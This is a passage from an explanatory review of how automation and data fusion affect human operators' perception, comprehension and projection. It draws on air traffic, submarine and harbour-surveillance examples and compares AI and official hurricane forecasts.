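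The perception questions also tested only what participants knew about an aircraft once it had been pointed out, because before answering they received a sketch showing where the three aircraft were. The scores therefore can't show whether the help made people more or less likely to overlook an aircraft, which is the main worry with a filtered display.

Comprehension was marginally better during manual periods than during automated ones (F(1,227) = 3.51, p = 0.062). Perry and colleagues suggest that some automation may take controllers out of the loop. But the computer turned the automation on when people were struggling with the gauge, so the automated periods tended to be busier, which may more simply explain the lower comprehension.

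The study reported no significant effect on projection, even though the acquisition aid displayed each aircraft's route, which is much of what a person needs to work out where it will go. Two seconds per sweep may have been long enough to read a destination but too short to compare routes and see which aircraft would meet. It is also possible that the aid helped but eight participants were too few to show it.

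The analysis table's results matter most for data fusion because the table brings together everything known about each aircraft, which is quite close to a fused picture. Perception was not significantly better with the table than under manual control. While the help was on, participants also landed fewer aircraft with the table than with any of the other three aids. They did worse on the gauge with either the table or the decision aid than with action implementation. Perry and colleagues had predicted higher workload under both the table and the decision aid because these aids' complex displays demand visual attention. However, fewer conflicts occurred with the table than with the decision aid, possibly because participants using the decision aid waited for a warning before thinking about what to do.

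### The journal version and the earlier NASA study

*Situation awareness implications of adaptive automation for information processing* (Kaber, Perry and colleagues, 2006), the journal version, adds a pilot study that used the standard form of SAGAT and found no significant differences in awareness between the conditions. The researchers then refined the measure by telling participants where the aircraft were and giving priority to the relevant ones, and the advantage in perception appeared. *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing*, a report on both experiments, shows that the pilot and the main experiment each used a different eight people. The evidence for this advantage therefore comes from one group of eight and depends on a measure that the team revised after a null result.

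Perry and colleagues had a reasonable motive for revising the measure. They cite Hauss and Eyferth (2003), who found that controllers remember significantly more about relevant aircraft than about irrelevant ones. Questions about aircraft that a controller has sensibly ignored would make any real difference between displays harder to detect. Even so, the result needs to be replicated with new participants and the measure fixed in advance.

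*Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002), an earlier experiment, had more participants but did not measure awareness. It assigned 40 students to five groups of eight, one for each mode. Most of the radar screen was hidden, and participants searched for aircraft through a small movable window. In the acquisition mode, the computer moved the window and could lock it on to an aircraft. In the analysis mode, the computer displayed a table of all the aircraft.

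While the help was on, participants did better on the gauge with automated acquisition or action implementation than with the table. The researchers attributed this to the table holding people's attention as they tried to work out the best order for clearing the aircraft. Both experiments thus found signs that a display can supply more information while leaving people less attention for everything else. In the 2002 study, help was supposed to turn on when workload was high and turn off when it fell. But the table did not lower workload, so participants who had switched to it were unlikely to return to manual control.

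The two experiments also classified their aids differently. The 2002 study grouped trajectory projection aids with information analysis, while Perry and colleagues used one as their example of information acquisition. Their best result is therefore weak evidence that automating acquisition is better than automating analysis. It may be better evidence for the aid's presentation, which put a few facts next to the aircraft they described, on the screen where the participant was already looking.

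### Experiments on cues and attention

Few experiments seem to have compared people using a fused picture with people using separate sensor displays and scored perception by itself. The nearest recent work tests parts of the idea. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 30 men in an armoured-vehicle simulator. When an enemy vehicle appeared, participants received a sound, a map showing its type and direction, or both. Awareness was higher with both than with either alone. A plausible reason is that the sound signalled when to look and the map showed where. The study did not report perception separately from the other levels.

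The study also recorded where people looked. When abnormal instrument readings became less frequent, participants spent less of their time looking at the instruments and more looking at the aiming point. Awareness scores were lower when an abnormal reading appeared in larger type than when it turned red, and the eye measurements suggested that the larger type drew more attention to the instruments. An alert about one track can therefore somewhat reduce the harbour officer's awareness of the rest of the water.

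Pei and colleagues also found lower awareness with a high level of automation, but at that level their simulator selected and loaded ammunition automatically, so the result has little bearing on fusion. Their conclusions also need some caution, because they list higher awareness among experienced operators as a finding even though the difference was not statistically significant in their own test.

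What people notice also depends on whether the aid is right. In *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, 72 participants controlled air traffic with a collision detection system. When the system was unreliable, people using higher levels of automation spotted collisions later than those whose aid only acquired information, even though the aircraft were on the screen for both groups.

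## What fusion does to comprehension

A fused display can show what a boat appears to be doing as well as where it is. When the system labels a track "fishing", "anomalous" or "hostile", it supplies a conclusion that the officer would otherwise have to reach alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley signed as chief scientist, includes among its goals that fusion should provide "meaningful understanding of the data in light of operational goals" as well as the data. Whether the label improves the officer's understanding depends on what it replaces.

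### How a machine arrives at a label

Many classifiers use Bayes' rule, which starts from how common each kind of vessel is and adjusts that figure as evidence comes in. Suppose one in every 1,000 small boats near the harbour is hostile, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. For each observation, the system multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often hostile boats show that feature than harmless ones do. The boat to the east might have three such features:

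- It sends no transponder signal (ratio 3).
- Its course passes within about 1 km of the site (ratio 10).
- It does not answer a radio call (ratio 10).

The odds become 3 × 10 × 10 / 999, or about 0.30, which is a probability of 23%. If the designers set the threshold at 20%, the display will show "hostile", even though more than three-quarters of the boats that match this description would be harmless. They might choose such a low threshold because a missed attack would do far more harm than a wasted trip by the patrol launch. An officer who doesn't know the threshold can't work out the 23% from the word "hostile".

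Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the observations are independent among boats of the same kind. A small boat with no transponder may well have no radio either, in which case its silence would add little evidence and the true probability would be lower than 23%.

A system can group tracks by comparing their courses, speeds and spacing over several minutes. Twenty vessels form 190 possible pairs, so if only 1% of unrelated pairs happen to move alike, the system will find about two false groups. It will find more in a ferry lane, where nearly every vessel follows the same course. Anomaly detectors use a record of ordinary traffic and flag whatever is rare in it. One that flags the rarest 1% of 300 daily passages will produce about three alerts a day even if nothing is wrong, and it will probably miss a smuggler who stays in the ferry lane at ferry speed.

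| Label on the display | What the system may have found | What an officer could wrongly conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Fishing boat" | Its size and speed resemble those of known fishing boats | It is here to fish |
| "Group of two" | Two vessels have kept the same course, speed and spacing | They are working together |
| "Anomalous" | Few recorded vessels took this route at this hour | It is dangerous |
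| "Hostile" | The estimated probability exceeds a threshold | An attack is nearly certain |

### Supplying the meaning or replacing the reasoning

Suppose a new officer can see the boat's position, course and speed but has not noticed how close the course comes to the site. A label that reads "passes 1 km clear; 6° turn would point it at site" lets the officer see this, which the raw track did not make obvious.

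Suppose instead that the label reads "passing traffic", which is correct as long as the boat holds its course. An experienced colleague who works through the geometry reaches the same conclusion and also knows that it depends on the boat not turning. The officer who only read the label may never have thought about a turn. As with a displayed forecast, the two would score equally if asked about the threat itself, but they would probably answer differently if asked what would change their minds.

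A label can also distort the officer's own reasoning. According to *Autonomous Horizons*, people combine a system's assessment with what they already know, so good advice can help but poor advice can badly mislead them. Even a sound assessment causes trouble if the officer doesn't know what went into it. In the example, the machine has already raised the odds of an attack tenfold because of the boat's course. If the officer sees "hostile", looks at the track and treats the course as new evidence, the odds rise tenfold again, from 0.30 to 3. The officer now puts the probability of an attack at 75%, using the same evidence from which the machine calculated 23%. The officer has mentally counted the course a second time, which is the same error as counting one radar report twice.

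### The active-processing account

Endsley and her colleagues explain the risk to comprehension by distinguishing active from passive processing. An officer who processes information actively picks out the facts that matter, relates them to one another and reaches a conclusion. In passive processing, the officer only accepts or rejects a ready-made conclusion. On this account, people understand and remember better what they have worked out themselves. Laboratory psychology gives this some support. In 1978, for example, Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf reported that people remembered words they had produced from cues better than words they had only read. However, remembering a list of words is very different from understanding what is happening in a harbour.

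*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a passive information processor as someone who watches what a computer or another operator does and agrees or disagrees with it. People in this role still need to understand the situation, but they no longer plan, decide or carry out the work. If they have to step in, they need an understanding that the role gave them little reason to build.

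A 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, shows how someone can have the facts without understanding them. According to Endsley, the pilots noticed that their aircraft had gone off course but spent several minutes trying to work out what the flight management system had done. She classes this as a loss of comprehension.

Such lapses could have causes other than passive processing. *Autonomous Horizons* also mentions displays that leave out information or feedback, and long periods of monitoring, since vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes. Either of these should affect perception too, so a good test of the active-processing account has to keep the facts visible and check whether people still understand less.

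### Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment

Endsley and Esin Kiris reported such a test in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of a simulated expert system, a program that recommends choices using stored knowledge. The experiment compared five levels of control:

- **Manual:** the person made every decision.
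- **Decision support:** the system made suggestions and the person decided.
- **Consensual:** the system decided but acted only if the person agreed.
- **Monitored:** the system decided and acted unless the person vetoed it.
- **Full automation:** the system decided and acted, and the person had no say.

The expert system later failed, and participants had to make the decisions unaided.

Automation lowered comprehension but not perception. Participants could still report the facts on the display, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the journey. After the failure, lower awareness was associated with slower decisions. Willems and Heiney (2002) write in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* that at lower levels of automation, people stayed involved in the decisions, kept more awareness and were better able to do the task by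 hand when needed.

A simple lapse of vigilance is an unlikely explanation because perception held up. People who had stopped looking should have missed the facts as well as their meaning. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, but they reached this largely by elimination and did not measure how much thinking people did. Participants under full automation also had little reason to work out what the facts meant, since their conclusions could not affect the route, and they may sensibly have saved themselves the effort. If so, their slow decisions after the failure reflect the time it takes to start thinking about a problem, and their ability to solve it may have been intact.

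The experiment is also only an indirect test of data fusion, because the expert system chose what to do, whereas a fused picture only labels a boat. The officer still has to decide whether to send the launch, and so has a reason to ask what the label means.

### Endsley and Kaber's opposite result

A later experiment found better comprehension when the machine did more of the choosing. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested thirty university students on a simulated control task described in Kaber and Endsley (1997). Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of the screen. Participants earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for letting them reach the deadline. They could not clear every box, so they needed a strategy for choosing which ones to process.

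The experiment covered all ten arrangements in Endsley's scheme of automation. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times to ask SAGAT questions about all three levels of awareness.

Only the comprehension scores differed significantly. They were higher at the four levels where the computer selected the strategy, alone or jointly with the student, than under manual control or at any other level. Workload was also lower when the computer helped with selection. Endsley and Kiris, by contrast, had found that comprehension fell as the machine took over decisions.

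Kaber and Endsley suggest that students who had to select, monitor and generate strategies had too little time left to perceive the targets. That explanation fits the data poorly, because perception scores did not differ significantly. Perhaps the students saw the boxes well enough but had no time to work out which mattered most. The computer's choices may also have revealed some of the answers. The comprehension questions covered the priority and completion status of tasks, and a student who watches a computer choose boxes in order can learn their priority without working it out.

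The design also produced little data for each level. With thirty students and ten levels, each level had an average of six trials with freezes, for a total of 18 freezes, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in perception or projection.

Students' comprehension was a poor guide to how well they returned to manual control, although better awareness had accompanied better recovery in the navigation experiment. Students took longest to recover from a failure after working at levels of automation that let them queue boxes in advance for the computer to process. One of these levels, automated decision making, was also among the four with the best comprehension. Kaber and Endsley think that students at these levels were concentrating on future tasks and so paid too little attention to the current state of the system.

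Awareness and performance also peaked at different levels of automation when the machine was in control only part of the time. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, considers the level of automation together with how long the computer and the person each have control. Kaber and Endsley published an experiment on these two variables in 2004 and found that intermediate levels of automation gave the best awareness, but low levels gave the best performance.

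### Time gained and reasoning lost

The stage of automation alone can't explain why comprehension fell in one experiment and rose in the other, since the machine took over choosing in both. The difference in pace may explain more. The navigation task posed separate decisions, so handing them to the machine removed the reasoning but freed little time that participants needed. In the box task, the boxes kept coming whether or not the student was ready, so giving up the selection left more time to follow everything else.

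If so, a label such as "passing traffic" should help most when the officer has thirty vessels to watch and would not have time to work out what most of the tracks mean. It should do most harm when there are only three, because it then replaces reasoning that the officer had time to do.

Willems and Heiney's own experiment gives this idea little support. They tested 16 certified air traffic controllers under light and heavy traffic with three sets of tools: paper flight strips, electronic strips that also indicated conflicts, and a fuller system that detected conflicts and let controllers try out plans. Each worked both as the radar controller, who directly controls the aircraft, and as the data controller, who assists and plans ahead. Awareness was lower with more automation and with heavier traffic. The fuller system seemed to help somewhat in light traffic, but not in heavy traffic, when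 controllers had the least time.

Willems and Heiney blame the way the two controllers shared the work. In heavy traffic, the radar controller needed more help from the data controller, who then had less time to plan with the new tool and read its conflict warnings. The tool also drew the data controller's eyes away from the radar display. Controllers trusted the tool less and used it least when traffic was heavy.

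However, the experiment is a rough test of comprehension, because its measures of awareness mixed questions about present and future aircraft with controllers' ratings of themselves. The results were also not entirely consistent. In one of the researchers' summaries, awareness was lowest with the middle set of tools and higher with either paper strips or the fuller system. The controllers had never seen the tool before the study, and with months of practice they might have learned when it was worth looking at. Where expert observers saw any difference between conditions, they rated performance better with more automation, even though awareness was lower.

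*Autonomous Horizons* concludes from the wider research that people keep their awareness more easily when automation gathers and presents information, or carries out tasks, than when it generates or selects options. This would favour a fused picture over a machine that recommends a response. But Endsley and Kaber's comprehension scores showed the opposite pattern when automation selected options, so whether the rule holds probably depends on how busy people are and what they are asked. A labelled picture also falls between the two categories, because the information it presents already contains a judgement.

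### Integrated submarine consoles

Integration can also help people when the machine draws few conclusions. *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control* (Michailovs, Pond and colleagues) studied this in a simulated submarine control room in Australia. The crew had to work out where surrounding vessels were and what they were doing. Two sonar operators detected and classified contacts, and an optronics operator classified them by periscope and estimated their range and course. Two others specialized in target motion analysis, which estimates a vessel's range, course and speed from data such as its changing bearing. A track manager set priorities and checked the quality of the results.

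The low-integration consoles resembled existing systems, in which information tends to stay where an operator or sensor produced it. For example, the sonar console showed a contact's bearing and how fast it was changing, but the motion analysis console did not, even though its operator needed both. Sonar operators' notes on speed and classification stayed on their own screens, as did the track manager's colour coding. Operators had to ask for what they needed and wait for an answer. The high-integration consoles gave each operator the relevant information regardless of its source.

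In the first study, 16 teams of six novices each spent nine hours on the experiment in a single day. The researchers measured awareness with SPAM and had operators rate their workload. They scored the team's picture by the distance between each contact's estimated and true positions, penalizing delay and giving more weight to important contacts. A warship within 5,000 yards counted nine times as much as a merchant ship behaving the same way more than 10,000 yards away.

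With high integration, teams maintained better awareness, built a more accurate picture and reported less effort. These results fit the active-processing account reasonably well, because operators still did much of the interpreting. They classified vessels and estimated their motion using data the consoles had combined. They had more time for this because they spent less time collecting bearings from the next desk.

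The results don't show how much of the gain was in comprehension. SPAM leaves the displays on, so an operator with an integrated console can look up some answers that a colleague with a separate console would have to ask for. Part of the improvement may therefore come from faster access to facts. The more accurate picture is better evidence that the operators used those facts well, although a team can place a contact more precisely without understanding why it is there.

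A second study, with 16 teams of five novices, raised the task load, changed the console designs and added an objective measure of workload. The benefit to awareness and the improvement on a scale of workload and usability appeared again. Other improvements in self-rated workload did not, and only some of the effects on team performance did. Michailovs and colleagues point out that the designs differed between the studies, so it is hard to tell whether the missing effects were unreliable or depended on features of the first consoles.

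The first study included only one team of six experts, too few to show whether experienced crews gain as much. Such crews might also lose more from the reduction in talking that integration can bring. Before the study, the researchers suggested that having to say information aloud might help everyone in the control room by drawing attention to contacts of interest and conflicting reports. If the sonar operator calls a contact a fishing boat and the periscope operator calls it a warship, the crew will hear the disagreement. On an integrated console, they may see only the most recent classification.

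## How automation can help people project ahead

An officer who understands what a boat is doing still has to work out where it will be in ten minutes. A computer can calculate this for every track on the screen at once and update the results after each radar sweep. Its forecasts are less dependable the more a vessel's future position depends on decisions made aboard rather than on its present motion.

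### Extrapolated tracks

The simplest aid draws a line ahead of each symbol on the display, on the assumption that the vessel will hold its course and speed:

x(t + τ) = x(t) + vτ,

where x(t) is the position now, v is the velocity and τ is how far ahead the system looks. If the errors in position and velocity are independent, the error of the forecast grows as

σ²(τ) = σₓ² + τ²σᵥ²,

where σₓ and σᵥ are the standard deviations of the position and velocity errors.

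The boat 10 km east and 1 km north of the site, heading west at 10 m/s, will pass 1 km from the site after 1,000 seconds. Suppose the system's estimates of the boat's north-south position and velocity have errors of 100 m and 0.5 m/s. The velocity error is equivalent to a heading error of about 3 degrees. After 1,000 seconds, the north-south position is uncertain by √(100² + 1,000² × 0.5²), or about 510 m.

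| Time ahead | Error of the forecast position |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s | 100 m |
| 100 s | 112 m |
| 400 s | 224 m |
| 1,000 s | 510 m |
| 2,000 s | 1,005 m |

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the boat has about a 16% chance of passing within 500 m of the site even if it never turns. The officer can't see this risk from a single line that passes 1 km from the site.

The 510 m figure is probably too low, because trackers usually calculate velocity from successive positions. Two radar fixes 283 seconds apart, each with an error of 100 m, give a velocity error of 0.5 m/s. But an error in the second fix shifts both the boat's estimated position and its projected course in the same direction, which raises the uncertainty to about 575 m.

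A slow turn could matter more than either error. A steady sideways acceleration of only 0.002 m/s² would carry the boat 1 km south in 1,000 seconds, far enough to reach the site. In the first minute, it would change the boat's sideways speed by just 0.12 m/s, too little for this tracker to detect.

### Warnings, probes, rankings and simulations

A closest-approach warning calculates how close each vessel will come and alerts the officer if the distance is below a limit. For two moving vessels, the system does the same calculation using their relative position and velocity. The boat sets off no alert at a limit of 500 m, but at 1.5 km it does, along with a good deal of harmless traffic.

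Air traffic controllers use conflict probes that compare aircraft's planned routes as well as their current velocities, so the probes can account for a turn or climb that has not yet begun. Some also let the controller test a route change for conflicts before giving the instruction.

A threat ranking sorts the tracks by some measure of urgency, and the choice of measure can change the order. Suppose a dinghy 3 km away is heading for the site at 2 m/s. It ranks above the boat by distance, but it needs 1,500 seconds to arrive, while the boat would need only 1,005 if it turned toward the site now.

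Simulation produces many possible futures instead of a single line. The system runs the forecast repeatedly with slightly different starting values and counts how often each outcome occurs. Here, about 160 of 1,000 simulated boats would pass within 500 m of the site. Rare outcomes need many runs, because an outcome with a 1% chance would be missing from 50 runs about 60% of the time but would appear about ten times in 1,000.

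A designer can also choose how much of the projection to leave to the person. In *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, Wickens and Morphew (1997) compared three displays with 18 pilots, who had to avoid another aircraft (the intruder) in a simulator. The baseline display predicted the pilot's own path but showed only the intruder's current state, so pilots had to extrapolate the intruder's path in their heads and compare it with their own. A second display also predicted the intruder's path, and a third included a "threat vector".

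### What people find hard

That comparison takes up limited working memory and attention that the pilot needs for flying. *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance* (Wickens, Gempler and Morphew, 2000) therefore considers predictors partly in terms of how much visual attention pilots have available.

People are also poor at allowing for acceleration. In 2003 Nicolas Benguigui and colleagues reported that people judging when an accelerating object would arrive relied on its speed alone. Suppose a boat 2 km from the site is doing 10 m/s and gaining 0.1 m/s every second. At constant speed it would arrive in 200 seconds, but with the acceleration it will arrive in about 124. The simple extrapolation formula also ignores acceleration, so the officer's estimate could match the display's and both be more than a minute late.

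Pilots judging the risk from nearby aircraft also tend to give distance too much weight compared with speed. The same error would rank the dinghy as a greater risk than the boat. When there are several vessels, their paths also interact. If the ferry slows to let a tanker pass, it may meet a trawler it would otherwise have missed, and the officer has to redo every comparison involving the ferry. A computer can recheck every pair of vessels before the next radar sweep.

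### Experiments with correct and incorrect forecasts

In one of the more direct tests, published in 2007, Xidong Xu, Christopher Wickens and Esa Rantanen had 24 pilots watch encounters on a cockpit traffic display and estimate when and how closely another aircraft would pass. An alert placed the miss distance, which the pilots were also estimating, in one of three categories and was right 83% of the time. Roughly half of the pilots relied on it, mainly in the harder encounters, and they estimated the miss distance better than pilots who saw the same encounters without alerts. When the alert was wrong, they did no worse than the pilots without alerts. The alerts seemed to make pilots inspect the traffic more closely, although the pilots also underestimated the time remaining.

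In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with a conflict detection aid. When the aid was reliable, it improved performance and reduced workload. In a second experiment, the aid was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

A difference between the two tasks may explain this. Xu's pilots had to estimate every encounter themselves, so a wrong alert was one piece of evidence among others. A controller with many aircraft to watch can use an aid to decide which pairs to examine, and may never look at a pair that the aid leaves out. The harbour officer's job is more like the controller's.

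A lower alert threshold would catch more conflicts but, as with radar detection, cause more false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* distinguishes this threshold from the system's ability to tell conflicts from harmless passes. In a dissertation on alarms in a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe ran four experiments in which people also did a tracking or working-memory task. Aids with higher false-alarm rates led to worse performance on the other task, so an aid meant to reduce the load on the officer's memory could instead disrupt it.

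More forecast information does not always help. Trapsilawati and Chen, in *Effects of Information Availability on Workload and Situation Awareness*, tested 30 air traffic controllers in three groups. One group had only the standard equipment. The second also had a vertical display, which predicted when and at what height an aircraft would reach each point on its route. The third had a trajectory display that added predictions of speed, position and rate of climb, in four separate panels.

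| Display | Correct awareness answers | Workload rating (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard equipment | 58.8% | 73.7 |
| Vertical display | 71.9% | 61.9 |
| Trajectory display | 57.1% | 67.4 |

The trajectory display showed everything the vertical display did and more, but it did not improve awareness over standard equipment. Trapsilawati and Chen suggest information overload as the cause. They also point out that the existing radar gave height only as a number in a label, so the vertical display filled a gap.

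The overall effect on awareness was only marginally significant (F(2,23) = 2.79, p = 0.08), and its degrees of freedom imply that four controllers' scores are missing. The researchers did not score projection separately. They asked the questions while the controllers worked, so the controllers may have read some correct answers off the screen. The workload result is a little stronger, but each group had about ten people, so neither result can establish how much forecast information is too much.

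Willems and Heiney found some evidence that controllers used a conflict probe to plan when they had time. With the full set of tools, controllers talked with the neighbouring sector for considerably longer in light traffic than in heavy traffic. One explanation the researchers offer is that light traffic left time to work out detailed solutions and discuss them with the controllers who would receive the aircraft. In heavy traffic, controllers had the same kind of forecast but less opportunity to act on it.

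Forecasts are useful in process control because plants respond slowly. An operator who opens a valve may wait several minutes to see the full effect, and by then may have opened it too far. In 2015 Shanqing Yin, Christopher Wickens and colleagues reported an experiment in which fifty people, none of them professional operators, ran a simulated mixing process. One group had no predictor and four had predictors of differing precision. Greater precision generally helped, but people performed best overall with an intermediate level. The two coarsest predictors were clearly inferior. Together with the air traffic results, this suggests that designers should work out which future values the operator needs before adding more.

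### Hurricane forecasts

In hurricane forecasting, a machine's projections now beat the experts' official ones. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model trained on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It produced 50 possible futures at a time in 2025 and produces 1,000 in 2026, partly to catch rare events such as a storm that strengthens very quickly.

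The US National Hurricane Center checks its own forecasts and the models' after each season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average errors in storm position for 2025, in nautical miles. Its baseline uses past storms and the current storm's motion but no information about the surrounding atmosphere, so it is a more refined version of the line on the officer's screen.

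| Forecast | Baseline | Official forecast | DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 230.9 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 403.7 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day forecasts had 18% less error than the official ones. The official forecasts were slightly better at five days, though that comparison covered only 59 forecasts. For storm strength, the two were about equally accurate in the Atlantic, and the official forecasts were better in the eastern Pacific.

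The gap in track forecasts appears to have widened in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to September 6, DeepMind's five-day track errors across the Atlantic and the Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones. Its forecasts of strength were again about as accurate as the official ones. These figures include no Atlantic hurricanes, because the only one that year, Isaias, came in October, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that DeepMind's model correctly forecast from the start that Isaias would reach the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first forecast Louisiana. The center's blended forecast was more accurate on the storm's strength.

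US forecasters treat the model as one source among several. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center began using AI models in operations in June 2025. In 2026, it added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine forecasts from several models. Specialists decide which models best capture a given storm and compare them with live aircraft and satellite data.

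As with sensor reports, blending forecasts helps most when their errors are independent. If two forecasts each have an error of 100 miles, averaging them cuts the error to about 71 miles when the errors are independent, but only to about 95 miles when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors. Their errors are probably not fully independent, though, because physics-based models helped produce the data used to train the AI models.

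Hogsett also says that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but the 2025 track figures don't support this for most lead times. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, which explains part of the shortfall. Models can shift a storm's predicted path sharply every six hours, and people deciding whether to evacuate a city need a stable forecast. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors for Hurricane Lowell in 2026, but its forecasts initially shifted far more than the official ones.

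An accurate forecast does not show what its readers could anticipate alone, and the verification tables include no forecasts by specialists working only from observations. The specialists who made the official forecast could consult DeepMind's model for most of 2025, so the tables compare the model with people who could use it. The tables also do not measure whether years of reading such forecasts weaken people's own ability to anticipate.

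The center also publishes a cone around each predicted track, sized to contain two-thirds of its official forecast errors from the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the cone's radius is 95 nautical miles at three days and 200 at five, a ratio of 2.1. Under the extrapolation formula, the ratio could be at most 5/3, or about 1.7, because the error grows at most in proportion to time. Hurricane forecast errors grow faster because the winds steering the storm also change.

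### Motion and intention

Both the harbour tracker and the hurricane model project physical motion. The tracker relies on velocity staying the same, and DeepMind's model relies on the atmosphere behaving as it did in the training data. Either assumption can be wrong, but a storm's path does not depend on intentions or on the forecast itself.

A boat's skipper may do both. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about traffic, where a car's software can't be certain of other road users' goals or decisions. Many driving systems therefore predict several futures for each road user. Averaging these predictions would be a mistake. In the earlier example, the system gave the boat a 23% chance of being hostile. If a hostile boat would head for the site and a harmless one would pass 1 km north of it, the weighted average position is 770 m north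 of the site, where the boat wouldn't be in either case. The officer needs to see both tracks and their probabilities.

Those probabilities depend on assumptions that simple extrapolation does not need. Designers have to list the possible goals, estimate how common each one is and specify how someone with that goal would behave. They may also have to assume that nobody is hiding a goal. An attacker who plans to turn at the last moment can behave exactly like passing traffic until the turn. Until that point, each new radar report fits both explanations equally well, so the probability stays at 23% no matter how many reports arrive.

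Conflict probes in aviation largely avoid this difficulty because pilots declare their routes and want others to know them. In simulator trials, airline pilots who could see another aircraft's intended path manoeuvred earlier and violated separation less often than with a standard traffic display. The benefit depends on the declaration being honest and up to date, and a smuggler, for example, can broadcast a false destination.

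People also respond to what the forecaster does. If the officer sends the patrol launch, the boat may turn away, stop or speed up, and a forecast made before the launch left no longer applies. Ullrich and colleagues describe a similar choice in automated driving, where predictions can either account for the car's own plan or ignore it. The car tends to drive more aggressively when they account for the plan, presumably because they show others making room, and more cautiously when they ignore it.

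### Events without precedent

Forecasting an event that has never happened is harder still, because there is no record from which to estimate how often it occurs. Ten years without an attack on the harbour do not show that the risk is close to zero. If attacks happened independently at a constant rate, that record would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as about one every three years. The record would be even weaker evidence about future risk if a new group acquired fast boats next spring.

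Physics can help people project some unprecedented events. Even if no boat has ever rushed the site from the east, the officer can calculate that one traveling at 10 m/s would take 1,005 seconds to reach it. The calculation gives the time available to respond, but not the likelihood of an attack.

A displayed probability of attack, by contrast, may rest mostly on a guess about how many boats are hostile. The 23% figure came from assuming that one small boat in 1,000 is hostile. If the assumption is one in 10,000, the same three observations give about 3%. Where no attack has ever occurred, the officer can't use past records to determine which assumption is right.

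## How automation can weaken people's own projection

An accurate forecast may leave the officer less able to anticipate events without it. This could happen in at least five ways, some much easier to reverse than others. An officer whose attention has lapsed might recover it within a minute of an alarm, but one who has lost a skill would still lack it at the start of the next watch.

### Five routes to weaker projection

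The officer may stop projecting the situation because working out the closest approach seems pointless when the screen already shows it. This extends the active-processing account from comprehension to projection. To test it, an experimenter could switch off the forecast without warning and leave the tracks visible. If this explanation is right, the officer should still know the boat's heading and speed but estimate its arrival more slowly or less accurately than a colleague who never had the forecast. The gap should close after the officer has had a few minutes to start thinking ahead again.

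A displayed forecast may also keep people from considering other outcomes. A single line running west past the site makes one outcome vivid, and even an officer who is thinking hard may overlook the possibility that the boat could turn or stop. Researchers can test this by asking officers what else the boat might do and how likely each possibility is. If the forecast has this effect, officers who see the line should name fewer alternatives than those who don't, and overestimate the probability of the displayed path. The effect should shrink when the display draws several paths.

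Smoothing can hide the trends from which people extrapolate. Trackers average out noise, but averaging also delays the first signs of a change. Suppose the boat is now 2 km east and 1 km north of the site and starts turning towards it at 1 degree per second. After 28 seconds, its bow points straight at the site. If the display shows the average heading over the last minute, that heading has changed by only

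(1/60) × ∫₀²⁸ t dt = 28²/120 ≈ 6.5 degrees.

The forecast line still passes about 730 m from the site, even though the boat could arrive there in a little over three minutes. An officer watching a live camera image might already have seen the bow swing. If smoothing is the problem, officers should do badly the first time they use the display, however closely they watch it, and should improve as soon as it also shows recent unsmoothed data.

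When the machine frees some of the officer's attention, the officer may turn to paperwork, a telephone call or dinner plans. If so, eye tracking, or asking what the officer is thinking about, should show that their attention has moved away from the harbour. The officer should miss facts about the present as well as the future, and an instruction to keep watching should prevent most of these misses.

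The skill itself may decay if the officer goes months without using it. If so, the officer should do worse without the forecast than before the forecast was introduced, even in a new scenario with time to build a picture. New officers who train with the forecast might score just as low without it because they never acquired the skill.

### The freed-capacity hypothesis

Automation could also strengthen projection by relieving people of other work. If matching radar and camera reports takes eight seconds per vessel, an officer with thirty vessels spends four minutes on each round before thinking about where any of them will go. Fusion can free up most of that time, along with the working memory used for matching. An officer who uses that time to think ahead also gets more practice at projection.

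The hypothesis is most plausible when the machine handles perception and sorting but leaves projection to the person. If the machine also forecasts, the officer would have to use the spare capacity on questions the forecast does not cover, such as how the boat will react to the patrol launch.

| Test | If automation weakens projection | If freed capacity strengthens it |
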